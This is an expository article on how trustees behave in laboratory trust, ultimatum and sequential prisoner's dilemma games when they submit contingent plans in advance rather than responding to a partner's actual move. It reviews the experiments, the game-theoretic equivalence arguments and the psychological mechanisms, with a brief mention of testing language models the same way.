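# Pre-committed contingent plans and cooperation in trust dilemmas

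## Trust games and the two ways of answering a partner's move

In a trust dilemma, two parties both gain if one takes a risk and the other reciprocates, but the second party gains more by not reciprocating. A seller whose customer pays before delivery is in the second party's position. Economists study trust dilemmas in the laboratory with small games played for real money, and they have two ways of recording what the second party does. They can let that person see the partner's move and then choose. Or they can ask in advance for a contingent plan, which lists one response for each move the partner might make, and carry out the response that matches the actual move. Standard game theory predicts the same decisions either way. Experiments can test whether people, language models and other trained agents reciprocate more often when they plan ahead.

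### One trustee, two procedures

*Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation* (Casari and Cason, 2007) reports a simple trust game played by students at Purdue University. Two players start with 10 experimental francs each, worth a dollar. The first player, the trustor, either keeps the 10 francs, which ends the game, or passes all of them to the second player, the trustee. The experimenters multiply the passed amount by five, so the trustee receives 50 francs, holds 60, and may send back anything from 0 to 60. Any return above 10 and below 50 leaves both players with more than they started with, but the trustee earns most by returning nothing, which leaves the trustor with 0.

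Under the direct-response method, the trustee first learns whether her partner passed the money and, if he did, decides how much to send back. If he kept it, she has no decision to make. Under the strategy method, she decides how much she would send back before learning what he did. If he passed the money, her choice determines what both of them earn. If he kept his francs, the experimenters ignore her choice and both earn 10.

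In *The strategy method lowers measured trustworthy behavior*, Casari and Cason (2009) used the strategy method to have 72 trustees plan their returns in advance. Only 45 of the 72 trustors passed, so 27 of those plans never took effect, but the experimenters still had them on record. Two further sessions used the direct-response method with 24 pairs. The 17 trustees who received a pass made a choice, and there is no record of what the other seven would have done. Casari and Cason found that trustees who planned returned less than those who responded directly.

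### The rules of the three games

Most research on trust uses a richer game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe designed in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Both players start with $10. The trustor sends any amount *s*, the experimenters triple it, and the trustee returns an amount *r*. The trustor ends with 10 − *s* + *r* dollars and the trustee with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. If the trustor sends everything and gets nothing back, the trustor ends with $0 and the trustee with $40. The trustor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled sum.

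Berg and colleagues had each pair play once and anonymously, which ruled out reputation, contracts and fear of punishment as reasons to repay. A trustee who cares only about money then returns nothing, and a trustor who foresees this sends nothing. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook page on the experiment, 30 of the 32 trustors still sent something, $5.16 on average. The trustees saw the actual transfer before they answered. Under the strategy method, a trustee would instead fill in a table with a row for each possible transfer, in whole dollars from $0 to $10.

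In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in turn whether to cooperate or defect. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011), a survey of 29 comparisons between the two procedures, describes a related experiment whose payoffs fit this game. Two cooperators earn 50 each and two defectors earn 30 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 15 and the defector earns 70. The second mover therefore chooses between 50 and 70 after cooperation and between 15 and 30 after defection, so defecting pays more in both cases. A plan specifies a response to each of the partner's two possible moves, so there are four possible plans: cooperate regardless, defect regardless, copy the partner, or do the opposite. Unlike the trustee in the Purdue game, this second mover can also respond to an unkind move.

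In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. A refusal usually leaves both with nothing, but in Casari and Cason's version, which used 60 francs, it left the responder with 10 and the proposer with 0. The game is not a trust dilemma, since nobody has a favour to repay, but it is relevant here because it shows the other side of reciprocity, the willingness to give up money to punish, and because its contingent plans are unusually compact. The responder names the lowest amount she will take, and the computer accepts every offer of at least that amount. This threshold is easy to write down, but to choose it she has to imagine offers that nobody has made yet. In the Purdue sessions the average minimum was 27 francs and the most common was 30. Three of the 72 responders demanded 59 or 60 francs, which Casari and Cason attributed to possible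 confusion.

### Where the strategy method came from

The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the method in 1967, in a much more laborious form than today's. According to Brandts and Charness, he wanted to improve on an older technique in which participants played move by move and wrote down their reasons for each choice. In Selten's procedure, participants first played the game in the ordinary way until they knew it well. Each then wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and modify as the experiment went on.

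In *How to Play 3x3-Games* (Selten, Abbink and colleagues, 2000), 36 economics students spent a winter semester developing rules for playing any two-player game with three options per player. They began with spontaneous play against anonymous opponents, then drew flow charts, which one of the researchers turned into computer programs. The programs competed in five tournaments of 500,000 games each, with feedback in between.

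Uhlich, Mitzkewitz and Selten (1997), in *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players*, applied the same procedure to a 20-period market with two firms. After three rounds of programming, the typical strategy set a cooperative target based on fairness and responded to the rival's moves towards or away from it with similar moves. Experienced planners wrote reciprocity into their plans without being told to. This does not show whether planning made them more reciprocal, because Selten's procedure uses spontaneous play to train participants for planning, not as a control group.

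The variant now in use drops most of this. Participants only fill in a response for each of several possible situations. As far as Brandts and Charness could establish, Mitzkewitz and Nagel were the first to call this simpler procedure the "strategy method", in 1993. Their responders decided in advance whether to accept or refuse each possible offer from 0 to 6, in steps of one half. The shared name is a little unfortunate, because a student who has spent months refining a flow chart has far more experience to plan with than one who has just read the instructions, even though both have "submitted a strategy".

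Experimenters like the simple version mainly because it yields more data. In an example Brandts and Charness take from Charness and Rabin, a first mover can choose an outside option that pays each player 550, or pass the decision to a responder. The responder chooses between 750 for the first mover with 375 for herself, and 400 each. She can give up 25 units to give her partner 350 more, so her choice is a clean measure of generosity. Only five of the 66 first movers passed, so the direct-response method would have yielded five responder choices, while the strategy method yielded 66. An experimenter could also get 66 by falsely telling every responder that her partner had passed, but experimental economists do not allow deception.

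Brandts and Charness add that a plan may draw out more thoughtful decisions and reveal more about motives. The standing objection is that it may do so by changing the decision. Alvin Roth, whom they cite, pointed out that people who must submit a whole strategy have to think about every situation, while people in live play can concentrate on the situations that arise. In the Charness and Rabin game, five responders had a partner who gave up a safe 550 and left the outcome in their hands. The other 61 answered about a situation that did not arise. If being trusted affects people in a way that imagining trust does not, those 61 answers add data, but not about how people respond to actual trust.

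### Complete, binding and visible plans

People often say that a player who plans ahead "commits" to a response. The word runs together three properties that need to stay apart.

A plan is complete if it gives a response to every move the partner might make. In the Purdue trust game, a single number is a complete plan for the trustee, who has nothing to decide if the partner keeps the money. Complete plans are harder to write for larger games. The first programs that Selten and colleagues received left 3.3 percent of choices unspecified, and the gaps did not disappear until the fifth tournament.

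A plan is binding if it runs automatically, so that its author cannot revise it after seeing the partner's move. It is visible if the partner can read it before moving and believes it will take effect. The strategy method in its usual form produces plans that are complete and binding but hidden. A hidden plan cannot persuade a trustor to trust, so any effect it has on how much a trustee repays must come through the trustee's own thinking.

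A plan's completeness, visibility and binding force can vary independently. In a 2007 trust experiment that Brandts and Charness describe, Fong and co-authors had trustees write a hidden plan for three cases, told them which case had occurred, and let them change their answer for a fee of 4 percent of their endowment. That plan was complete but only loosely binding. A promise, by contrast, is visible but not binding. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) studied non-binding messages that players in a trust game exchanged before they moved.

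Casari and Cason varied visibility and binding force within one design, a "partnership game". Two players choose high or low effort at the same moment. If both choose high, they produce 60 francs, and the stronger partner divides them. A player who works hard alone gets 0 while the other gets 10, and two low efforts pay 10 each. Each of three groups played under a different rule:

| What the stronger partner did | Pairs reaching joint high effort | Average payment fixed for the weaker partner |
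|---|---|---|
| Fixed a binding division that the weaker partner could not see | 18% | 10.8 francs |
| Announced a division, then stayed free to choose another | 36% | 11.9 francs |
| Announced a division that was binding | 60% | 21.4 francs |

(The payments are averages over stronger partners who chose high effort.)

The announcements in the middle row were mostly unreliable. Stronger partners most often promised an even split, but they paid exactly what they had promised in only 43 of 174 cases. The announcements still doubled the rate of joint effort but hardly changed the amount paid. Stronger partners became markedly more generous only when the plan was both visible and binding. They had a selfish reason to be generous, because weaker partners chose high effort 99 percent of the time when the announced payment was 30 francs and 3 percent of the time when it was below 10. The game is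 not a pure test of trust, because both players take a risk at once and an announcement also helps them coordinate. Still, the gap between the first row and the last is a good reason not to treat results about visible contracts as evidence about the strategy method, where the plan stays hidden.

### Two meanings of "more cooperative"

A trustee can be more cooperative in level, meaning that she returns more on average, or in conditionality, meaning that her return depends more strongly on what the trustor did. For example, one trustee might return $10 whatever she receives, while another returns nothing for a transfer of $5 and $20 for a transfer of $10. If half the trustors send $5 and half send $10, both trustees return $10 on average, but only the second trustee's returns give trustors a reason to send more.

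In the first treatment of the experiment by Berg and colleagues, transfers of $5 brought back $7.17 on average and transfers of $10 brought back $10.20. In a second treatment, new participants read a summary of the earlier results before playing. Transfers of $5 then brought back $7.14 on average, and transfers of $10 brought back $13.17. Sending $10 instead of $5 thus brought back about $3 more in the first treatment and about $6 more in the second. EconPort reports that the link between amounts sent and returned grew significantly stronger, but the averages are based on few people. In the first treatment, six trustors sent $5 and five sent $10.

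A trustee who returns more when she is sent more is not necessarily reciprocating. If she dislikes unequal outcomes and does not care whether her partner was kind, she would return twice whatever he sent, because that leaves them both with equal sums. Her table of responses would still look highly reciprocal. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, objected that experiments with a single trust game implicitly assume such motives away, and used three different games to separate them. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, had the same people in Russia, South Africa and the United States play both the trust game and a dictator game. In a dictator game, one player divides money and the other has no move, so whatever the divider gives cannot be repayment.

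The choice of game limits what a comparison can detect. In the all-or-nothing game at Purdue, the trustee has a real choice after only one of the partner's possible moves, so an experimenter can measure how much trustees repay but not how repayment depends on the partner's move. The sequential prisoner's dilemma allows both measurements. The rate of cooperation after a cooperative move measures how often second movers repay trust, and the difference between that rate and the rate after a defection measures how much the partner's move matters. Averages over all moves can mislead, because direct-response data contain only the moves first movers made, while a set of plans covers every possible move equally. Unless the experimenter weights the planned responses by how often first movers made each move, the two methods can give different averages even if every second mover behaves identically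 under both.

### Learned agents

The same two procedures apply to learned agents, which here means language models and agents trained by reinforcement. A researcher can ask a language model for the full table of returns in one prompt, or state the trustor's actual transfer and ask for a single number. The researcher can also start the same model afresh for each procedure, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first round. An agent trained by reinforcement plays many rounds and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. It already has something close to a complete plan, since its policy, the rule that turns each observation into an action, gives some response to any move it can observe. Further training can still change that policy, and a partner may not be able to inspect it, so whether the plan is binding or visible depends on how the researchers set up the game.

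## What game theory predicts for hidden and visible plans

If a trustee makes a repayment plan in advance and keeps it hidden, ordinary game theory predicts the same repayment as under direct response. If the plan is visible and binding, the theory predicts that even a selfish trustee will repay. The hidden-plan prediction is more disputed because its proof relies on assumptions that real people may not satisfy.

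### Why a hidden plan should change nothing

Write *s* for the trustor's move and *r*(*s*) for the response that the trustee enters for that move. Let *u*(*r*, *s*) be the value she puts on the outcome when she answers *s* with *r*, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability she gives to move *s*. A planner chooses her entries to make this sum as large as possible, adding over all the moves the trustor might make:

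Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*r*(*s*), *s*)

Each entry appears in only one term of the sum, so she can choose the entries one at a time. For example, changing the return for a $5 transfer does not affect the term for a $10 transfer. Within a term, *p*(*s*) multiplies every option by the same positive number, so it does not change which option is best. Her entry for *s* is therefore the response that maximises *u*(*r*, *s*), the same response a direct responder picks after seeing *s*.

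In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover might earn 50 by answering cooperation with cooperation and 70 by defecting. If she values keeping faith with a cooperative partner at 25, cooperating leaves her 5 better off, because she gives up only 20 in earnings. When she plans her response before her partner moves, her expected gain from planning to cooperate is 0.5 if she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability 0.1, and 4.5 if she thinks the probability is 0.9. Both gains are positive, so she plans to cooperate in either case.

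The proof does not require her to be selfish, but her utility function must be the same in both procedures and depend only on the partner's move and the response that takes effect, not on unused entries or her beliefs. She must weight outcomes by their probabilities and always pick the best option. Each of the partner's moves must have some chance of happening, and nothing she writes may alter those chances, which is why it matters that the plan is hidden.

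Theorists have long considered this kind of equivalence desirable. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Thompson, who in 1952 called two games strategically equivalent if they have the same reduced normal form. That form is a table of the outcomes of every combination of complete plans, with plans that always produce the same outcomes listed only once. Kohlberg and Mertens argued in 1986 that a good theory of equilibrium should treat such games alike. Selten, who introduced the strategy method, disagreed. He and Harsanyi held that the solution of a game with a sequence of moves has to depend on the sequence.

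Chen and Schonger (2023) state in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* that the strategy method and direct response are strategically equivalent if and only if each player's utility from every outcome under the strategy method equals a constant plus a positive multiple of that player's utility from the corresponding outcome under direct response. An experimenter can match the payments across the two procedures but cannot observe the utilities. Preferences that depend only on the final payments to both players meet this condition, so altruism and a dislike of inequality do not by themselves create a difference between the procedures.

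Feelings about the partner also need not make people choose differently in a plan than in person. In one of Chen and Schonger's examples, the first player announces that she loves or hates the extremist group ISIS, and the second player, who supports the group, decides whether to share $2 with her. The supporter prefers to share with a fellow supporter and to keep everything from an opponent. This preference is not about money alone, but it depends on the message and the payment, which are the same in both procedures, so the supporter makes the same choices either way.

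Without the requirement that every move be possible, a hidden plan can differ from a direct response even when both players care only about money. Suppose the trustor in the Purdue game is certain to keep his 10 francs. A trustee who plans to return 5 loses nothing by it, and the trustor still has no reason to pass, so neither wants to change. A direct responder who held 60 francs would return nothing. Theorists usually exclude plans like the trustee's because returning 0 weakly dominates returning 5, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. But as Chen and Schonger note, game theorists may disagree about how often people play dominated strategies. A hidden plan can therefore look a little generous merely because the trustee expected never to have to carry it out.

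### Errors when an entry may not count

People make mistakes, and it is plausible that they make more of them when less is at stake. An entry in a plan has less at stake than a direct response, because it may never take effect. Economists often model this with a logit rule. If repaying is better than not repaying by a utility gain of *g*, the probability of repaying is

1 / (1 + exp(−λ*pg*))

where *p* is the probability that the choice counts and λ is a precision parameter. With λ at 0 the trustee chooses at random, and with a very large λ she almost never errs. A direct responder knows that her choice counts, so her *p* is 1. With λ set to 1, the rule gives these probabilities of repayment:

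| Utility gain from repaying | Trustor has already trusted | Trust has probability 1/2 | Trust has probability 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | 73% | 55% |
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 45% |

Planning moves each trustee's chance of repaying towards 50 percent. This makes people who want to repay look less trustworthy and people who want to betray look more trustworthy, so the average effect depends on the proportion of each. If 70 percent of trustees have a gain of −2 from repaying and the rest have +2, direct response produces 35 percent repayment and planning at even odds produces 41 percent, although no one has become kinder.

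Conditionality also shrinks. Suppose a second mover gains 2 by cooperating after cooperation and loses 2 by cooperating after defection. Under direct response, she cooperates 88 percent of the time after cooperation and 12 percent after defection, a difference of 76 percentage points. If she plans and thinks the two moves are equally likely, the difference falls to 46 points, although her average over the two moves stays at 50 percent. The numbers are the same if she errs in choosing among whole plans rather than in choosing each entry separately, because the logit formula for a sum of terms splits into a separate formula for each term.

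In games with more than two options, errors move the average choice towards the middle of the range. A trustee in the Purdue game who picked a return at random between 0 and 60 francs would send back 30 on average, three times what the trustor needs to break even. Errors therefore do not easily explain Casari and Cason's finding that planners returned less than direct responders, unless the direct responders were already returning more than half of the money.

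*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) develops an equilibrium theory in which players make this kind of error and expect others to do the same. Its predictions systematically violate invariance, and they matched laboratory results from Schotter and co-authors on games that differed only in presentation. McKelvey and Palfrey also re-examined data from the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game or to pass and let the total grow. Their model accounted for passing that researchers had attributed to altruism, so a rise in planned cooperation does not necessarily reflect a rise in goodwill. Hu and colleagues got their best fit to new centipede data by combining such errors with a model in which players underestimate one another's sophistication.

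Planning may change λ. Fehr and co-authors, whom Chen and Schonger cite, suggested that planners may put less effort into each decision because each one earns less, while Casari and Cason suggested that planning may make people think harder. If planning doubled λ from 1 to 2 while the chance of trust was one half, the two changes would cancel and repayment would stay at 88 percent.

### Credit for a plan that may never run

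A trustee may enjoy thinking of herself as someone who repays trust. If just writing down a generous entry gives her that satisfaction, she gets it whether or not the trustor passes, but she has to honor the entry only if he passes.

Suppose the trustee in the Purdue game can return either 20 francs or nothing, and that she values deciding to return 20 at 15 francs, whether or not she ends up having to pay. As a direct responder, she knows the trustor has passed, so returning 20 francs would cost her more than the decision is worth, and she returns nothing. If she instead plans before knowing whether the trustor will pass, and expects this with probability 0.625, the share who passed in the Purdue strategy-method sessions, her expected cost is 12.5 francs and she plans to return 20. In general, a trustee who values the decision at *b* and would have to pay *c* plans to repay when the probability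 *p* that the trustor passes is below *b*/*c*, which is 0.75 in this example.

The trustor cannot see her plan, but he may understand how she thinks. If he were sure to pass, she would face the full cost of repaying and return nothing, so he would regret passing. If he were sure to keep his money, planning to return 20 would cost her nothing, so she would do it and he would regret keeping it. In equilibrium, a trustor who cares only about his average earnings passes three quarters of the time, and she plans to repay half the time. Under direct response, the same two people would never trust or repay. The hidden plan raises both trust and repayment here because it lowers the expected cost of generosity.

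Chen and Schonger use an ultimatum game to show that the satisfaction can also come from toughness. A proposer divides 50 by offering either 25 or 10. The responder gets an extra benefit *b*, between 0 and 10, from not having agreed to the unfair offer. He accepts an actual offer of 10, since 10 is more than *b*. If he has to plan before seeing the offer, and thinks the low offer has probability *p*, a plan to accept both offers earns him 25 − 15*p* on average, and a plan to accept only the fair offer earns him 25 + *b* − 25*p*. He prefers the tougher plan when *p* is below 0.1*b*. If *b* is 5, he plans to refuse the low offer whenever he thinks its probability is below one half. The proposer then gets 40 and the responder 10 under direct response, but each gets 25 under the strategy method.

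This makes the effect on trust games harder to interpret than the phrase "good intentions" suggests. A trustee who prides herself on repaying kindness will plan larger returns for generous transfers, and one who prides herself on not being a pushover will plan smaller returns for stingy ones. If a trustee cares about both, the returns in her table will rise more steeply with the transfer, whereas errors make them rise less steeply.

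The satisfaction changes the prediction only if it does not shrink in proportion to *p*. If she feels good about repaying only when her entry takes effect, *p* multiplies both the benefit and the cost, and the original proof applies again. Chen and Schonger also point out that some ways of valuing the decision itself leave the prediction unchanged. For example, a responder who takes pride in committing to accept unfair offers, in the spirit of turning the other cheek, behaves just like a selfish one, who would have accepted anyway.

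Entries can also affect one another. A trustee who fills in a row for every transfer from $0 to $10 sees all her answers together and may want them to look consistent. If so, the step in the proof where she chooses each entry separately no longer holds. Chen and Schonger report companion experiments in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, where differences between the procedures were as large as other treatment effects that experimenters measure. Small changes in what participants noticed could reverse the direction of a treatment effect.

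### What the partner's trust reveals

If people repay because they would feel guilty otherwise, it matters what they think their partner was hoping for. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, measure how far a player is let down by comparing his payoff with what he expected before play started:

let-down = max(0, expected payoff − actual payoff)

The other player feels guilty about the part of the let-down that she could have avoided. Her utility is her money minus θ times that part, where θ is her sensitivity to guilt. In the Purdue game, the trustee can always avoid the whole let-down because she holds 60 francs. If the trustor expected 25 back, each franc of that 25 the trustee keeps raises her utility by 1 and reduces it by θ through guilt. She returns the full 25 if θ is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1.

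How much she returns then depends on her guess about his hopes, and his move is evidence about them. A self-interested trustor who gives up a safe 10 francs must have expected at least 10 in return. Amdur and Schmick (2012), in *Does the Direct-response Method Induce Guilt Aversion in a Trust Game?*, found that trustors who trusted thought on average that 38 percent of trustees would repay, while those who did not trust thought that 21 percent would. A trustee who sees her partner trust her therefore has reason to think his hopes are higher than average. If guilt moves her, she should repay more than a trustee who has only an average partner in mind.

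But a planner can make the same inference. Her entry for trust matters only if the trustor trusts her, so she can ask what such a trustor would have expected. If he keeps his money, she has not let him down and feels no guilt. The expected guilt and the expected monetary gain from a selfish entry are therefore both proportional to *p*, and a planner who reasons carefully enters exactly what she would return under direct response. Guilt makes people return more under direct response than when planning only to the extent that planners fail to reason this way.

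Amdur and Schmick tested the prediction at Muhlenberg College in a game where the trustee repaid by rolling a die that settled the final payments. Ten of 24 planners (42 percent) chose to repay, compared with ten of the 18 direct responders whose partners had trusted them (56 percent). The difference is in the predicted direction but far from significant (*p* = 0.37), and with so few trustees, a true gap of 30 percentage points would also fit the data. Trustees' beliefs were similar in both groups. When asked afterwards what the trustors who had trusted would have guessed, planners said 43 percent on average and direct responders said 46 percent. Because planners were asked about trustors who had trusted, the question could have hidden a gap that existed when they made their plans.

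A more serious problem for the guilt explanation is that, across both groups, trustees who repaid gave lower estimates of what their partners expected (40 percent) than trustees who did not repay (49 percent), although this difference was not significant either. Amdur and Schmick mention a refinement by Kawagoe and Narita, in which people feel guilty only about expectations they raised themselves, typically with a promise. On that view, a hidden plan and a direct response should produce equal guilt, and only a plan announced to the trustor should produce more.

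Under reciprocity, by contrast, the trustee cares about how kind her partner has been, and she judges his kindness by what she believes when she chooses. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) defines a player's kindness as the payoff he believes he is giving the other player, minus the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given, leaving out wasteful options. The other player's utility is her own money plus *Y* times her kindness times the kindness she perceives from him. Repaying kindness with kindness, or unkindness with unkindness, therefore raises her utility.

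They apply this to a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The second mover always defects after a defection. After cooperation, she cooperates if *Y* is above 1, defects if *Y* is below 0.5, and randomises in between.

Suppose a second mover has *Y* = 2. Her partner has cooperated and expects her to match his move, so he has given her 1 when he could have given her 0, which is 0.5 above the midpoint. Cooperating would lower her payoff by 1 and raise his by 2. The reciprocity term for raising his payoff is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is more than the 1 she gives up, so she cooperates.

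Now suppose she plans before he moves and judges him by what she expects him to do, still believing that he expects her to match his move. If she puts the chance of cooperation at 0.6, she expects him to give her 0.6 on average, 0.1 above the midpoint. The extra 2 for him is then worth 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 to her, less than the 1 she would give up by cooperating, so she plans to defect. If she puts the chance at 0.8, his average kindness is 0.3, the extra 2 is worth 1.2 to her, and she plans to cooperate. In both cases she plans the same response to cooperation and to defection, because she has to judge him before he has done anything that could change her opinion.

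Real planners plan different responses to different moves, as the participants who programmed duopoly strategies for Uhlich and colleagues did. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger call unconditional cooperation very implausible in this game, and they criticise Matthew Rabin's earlier normal-form theory for permitting it. A more realistic planner imagines each move in turn and partly adjusts her opinion. The less she adjusts, the more similar her planned responses are, and the less she reciprocates trust if she began with a low opinion of her partner.

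A player's preferences can change during play because her opinion can. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accept this and add that if a player could bind herself in advance, the theorist should draw a different game tree. The strategy method lets her bind herself, so their theory gives no reason to expect the two procedures to give the same results.

Their assumption about beliefs is open to dispute. Jiang and Wu (2019) argue that people do not always judge kindness by their most recent beliefs, and show with an example that a different updating rule changes the equilibrium. However, *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* found experimentally that second movers behaved in line with the original theory in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. This supports the theory's account of second movers but does not show whether planners fail to update their beliefs.

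### Feelings that only a real move provokes

A trustee might know exactly what her partner hoped for and judge his kindness correctly in advance, yet still respond differently when the money arrives. In that case, her utility function itself differs between the two procedures.

Suppose repaying costs a trustee 20, and her principles make it worth 12 to her. If someone has trusted her, she also feels gratitude, which makes repaying worth another 15. She therefore repays if she responds directly, when repaying is worth 27 to her, but not if she has to plan before being trusted, when she feels no gratitude yet and repaying is worth only 12. She would plan to repay if she foresaw the gratitude and gave it full weight, so the mechanism depends on people failing to anticipate their future feelings or giving them too little weight.

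Temptation and anger, as well as gratitude, may affect her choice. Holding the sixty francs may tempt her in a way that reading about them did not, which would make direct responders repay less. An unkind move may provoke anger. Chen and Schonger cite Brandts and Charness's survey, which found that participants punish significantly more often under direct response. This fits anger well, but it does not imply that participants also repay more after good treatment. In a trust game the trustee can punish only by returning less, so anger and gratitude together would make direct responders' returns depend more strongly on the transfer.

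A related psychological theory, also cited by Chen and Schonger, holds that distance affects how people think. Someone planning a holiday a year ahead thinks about fun and relaxation, while someone leaving next week thinks about restaurant reservations. By analogy, a planner might think about what sort of person repays trust, while a direct responder thinks about 20 francs, which would make the planner more likely to repay. Emotion is therefore a clear reason to expect planners and direct responders to behave differently, but an experimenter can't firmly predict the direction of the difference without also knowing which feeling the move provokes.

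### When the trustor can read the plan

We can explain why a visible plan changes behaviour without any of these complications. Suppose the trustee in the Purdue game cares only about money and cannot commit herself. The trustor foresees that she will return nothing, so he keeps his 10 francs and she is left with 10. If she can instead show him a binding plan to return 11 of the 60 francs she would hold, he gets 11 by passing and 10 by keeping his money, so he passes. She gains 50 francs, returns 11, and ends up with 49 instead of 10.

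In the earlier sum, *p*(*s*) now depends on *r*. When the trustee raises the planned return, she changes both the chance that the trustor passes and what she pays him if he does. This gives her a reason to return money apart from guilt, gratitude or self-image.

A real trustor might refuse to pass for a single franc of profit. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a pass rises in a straight line from 0 at a planned return of 10 to certainty at 30, roughly the range over which weaker partners in Casari and Cason's partnership game became willing to work hard. A selfish trustee who plans to return *r* in this range then earns on average

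10 + (*r* − 10)(50 − *r*) / 20

which is largest at *r* = 30. Her best plan is to split the 60 francs equally. At a return of 11 she would earn only about 12 francs, because the trustor would nearly always keep his money. An observer who saw only the plan could easily mistake her for someone who cares about fairness.

When the plan is hidden, the trustee has no financial incentive to plan a return. If trustors pass with probability 0.625 whatever she writes, she earns 41.25 francs on average by planning to return nothing and 34.38 by planning to return 11. Giving up those almost 7 francs can't make the trustor more likely to pass, because he chooses without knowing what she wrote. Amdur and Schmick similarly argue that both players in their own game would do better on average if they could commit to trust and repayment, but that they cannot because the trustor does not see the trustee's decision.

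A visible plan that isn't binding does not help a selfish trustee either. She could announce that she will return 11, but once the trustor passes, she would still prefer to keep everything, and a trustor who knows this ignores the announcement. The broken promises in the partnership game fit this reasoning, but the extra joint effort that followed the announcements does not.

The example assumes that only the trustee has a plan to show. In program equilibrium, both sides submit strategies that can read each other, so each side can make its cooperation depend on the other's plan.

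### Telling the mechanisms apart

When plans are hidden, an average difference between planned and direct responses is weak evidence about its cause. Concern for self-image can raise planned repayment while the absence of gratitude lowers it, so an experiment could find no difference even though both effects were present. Researchers can learn more by telling trustees how likely they are to be trusted, asking for the same choice several times, or adding a delay before a direct response.

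| Mechanism | Effect of planning on repayment of trust | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that grow as stakes shrink | Up if most trustees prefer to betray, down if most prefer to repay | Repeated choices become less consistent and approach chance as trust becomes less likely |
| Credit for good intentions | Up | Planned repayment keeps rising, beyond the level of chance, as trust becomes less likely |
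| Guilt or reciprocity that depends on beliefs | Usually down | The gap closes when planners learn what trustors who trust expect, or picture each move as already made |
| Emotion provoked by a real move | Down if trust provokes gratitude, up if money in hand provokes greed | The gap shrinks when direct responders must wait before they choose, although their beliefs stay the same |
| Visible and binding plan | Up, even for selfish trustees | The extra repayment disappears when the same plan is hidden |

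## Trust experiments that compare the two methods in people

Experiments with people give little reason to think that planning in advance makes trustees repay more. Some found that planners repaid less, others found no difference, and most were too small to distinguish between these two results. Four of them used a separate group of trustees for each method, so that no one's plan could influence her later response. One of these, by Casari and Cason at Purdue, used the all-or-nothing game. In two others, by Meidinger and co-authors (1999) and Solnick (2007), the trustor could choose how much to send. Brandts and Charness report the figures for all three. In the fourth, at Muhlenberg College, trustees repaid by rolling a die.

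| Experiment | What it measured | Planned response | Direct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casari and Cason | Average return, out of 60 francs | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Meidinger and co-authors | Trustees classed as cooperative | 5 of 19 (26%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Muhlenberg College | Trustees who repaid | 10 of 24 (42%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Solnick | Share of money returned | 30.8% | 29.6% |

### A profit under one method and a loss under the other

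Only the Purdue result is clearly significant among the four (*p* = 0.026), and the difference is large enough to determine whether trusting is profitable. A trustor who passes gives up 10 francs. Direct responders sent back 12.6 francs on average, for a gain of 2.6, while planners would have sent back 7.4, for a loss of 2.6.

Most of the gap seems to come from trustees who either split the money or kept it all. Planners were 50 percent more likely than direct responders to return nothing, and less than a third as likely to return half of the available surplus. We would expect roughly this pattern if actually being trusted persuades some people to share equally.

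Trustors passed almost as often when trustees planned (63 percent) as when trustees responded directly (71 percent). Either they did not foresee that planners would return less, or they had reasons other than profit to pass.

The result depends on only 17 direct responders. If three of them had returned nothing instead of 30 francs, their average would have fallen by 5.3 francs, enough to erase the gap between them and the planners. The gap was also small in money terms. At ten francs to the dollar, planners returned 52 cents less.

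### Two experiments too small to settle it

Meidinger and co-authors gave each player 50 units. Trustors sent almost the same amount on average under both methods, 30.5 when trustees planned in advance and 30.0 when they responded directly. But under direct response, more of the transfers were either nothing or the full 50 (a marginally significant difference). The researchers concluded that the method matters, partly because players try to manipulate each other's emotions. A trustor who knows that his partner will see his move can hope to impress her by sending everything. He has less reason to try if she has already filled in her table.

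Brandts and Charness found the comparison inconclusive. Direct responders cooperated 16 percentage points more often than planners, but with 19 trustees in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 points more cooperation with planning to 46 points more with direct response.

The Muhlenberg gap is about the same size and just as uncertain. In the two experiments combined, 18 of 37 direct responders repaid trust, compared with 15 of 43 planners. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The two games differ, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that these experiments neither confirm the Purdue result nor count strongly against it.

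The Muhlenberg game is a useful test of guilt because it hid the trustee's choice from the trustor. The two groups sat in separate classrooms, and every trustee rolled a die, including those who had chosen not to let the roll count. A trustor who earned little could not tell whether his partner had let him down or had rolled badly. Trustees therefore had little reason to fear exposure, which made any effect of guilt easier to detect. In the direct-response sessions, each trustee received a sheet of paper showing her partner's decision. The experimenters expected the word "In" to remind her that someone was counting on her, but the reminder had no significant effect.

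The modest difference in repayment nearly disappears if we count completed exchanges, in which one player trusted and the other repaid. These made up 29 percent of pairs when trustees planned (7 of 24) and 30 percent when they responded directly (10 of 33). The rates are so close because slightly fewer trustors trusted under direct response.

### Cash on the table

Solnick compared four ways of playing the investment game. Players exchanged real dollar bills in one, and play money that they converted later in another. In the other two, they wrote down the amounts, and the trustee either responded directly or planned a return for each of the 11 possible transfers.

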